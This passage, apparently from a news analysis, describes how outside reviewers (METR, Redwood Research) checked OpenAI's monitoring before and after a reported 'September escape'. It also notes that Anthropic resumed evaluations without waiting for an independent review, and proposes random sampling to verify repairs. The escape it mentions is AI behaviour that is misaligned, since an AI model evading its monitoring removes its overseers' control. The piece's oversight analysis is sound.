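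METR and Redwood Research came closest to checking those systems. But their pilot review covered the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that monitoring while they worked. The review ended on 11 August, before the largest run resumed and well before the September escape. In October, they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times.

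Readers also could not check much for themselves. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Withholding some details is legitimate, since publishing a list of working exploits would be dangerous. Without describing any repairs, the reviewers could still state how many they had tested and how many had worked.

Anthropic resumed evaluations based on its own checks and promises from its partners. In August it was planning an independent review with METR, but it did not wait for the result before resuming.

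Checking repairs needn't delay a restart by much. An outside reviewer could choose repairs at random from the developer's list and try to repeat each original fault in an isolated copy of the system. If the list is long and the fault doesn't recur in any of 59 checks, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than one repair in twenty had failed. The reviewer should also test every repair to the most dangerous faults, since a random sample could easily miss one.
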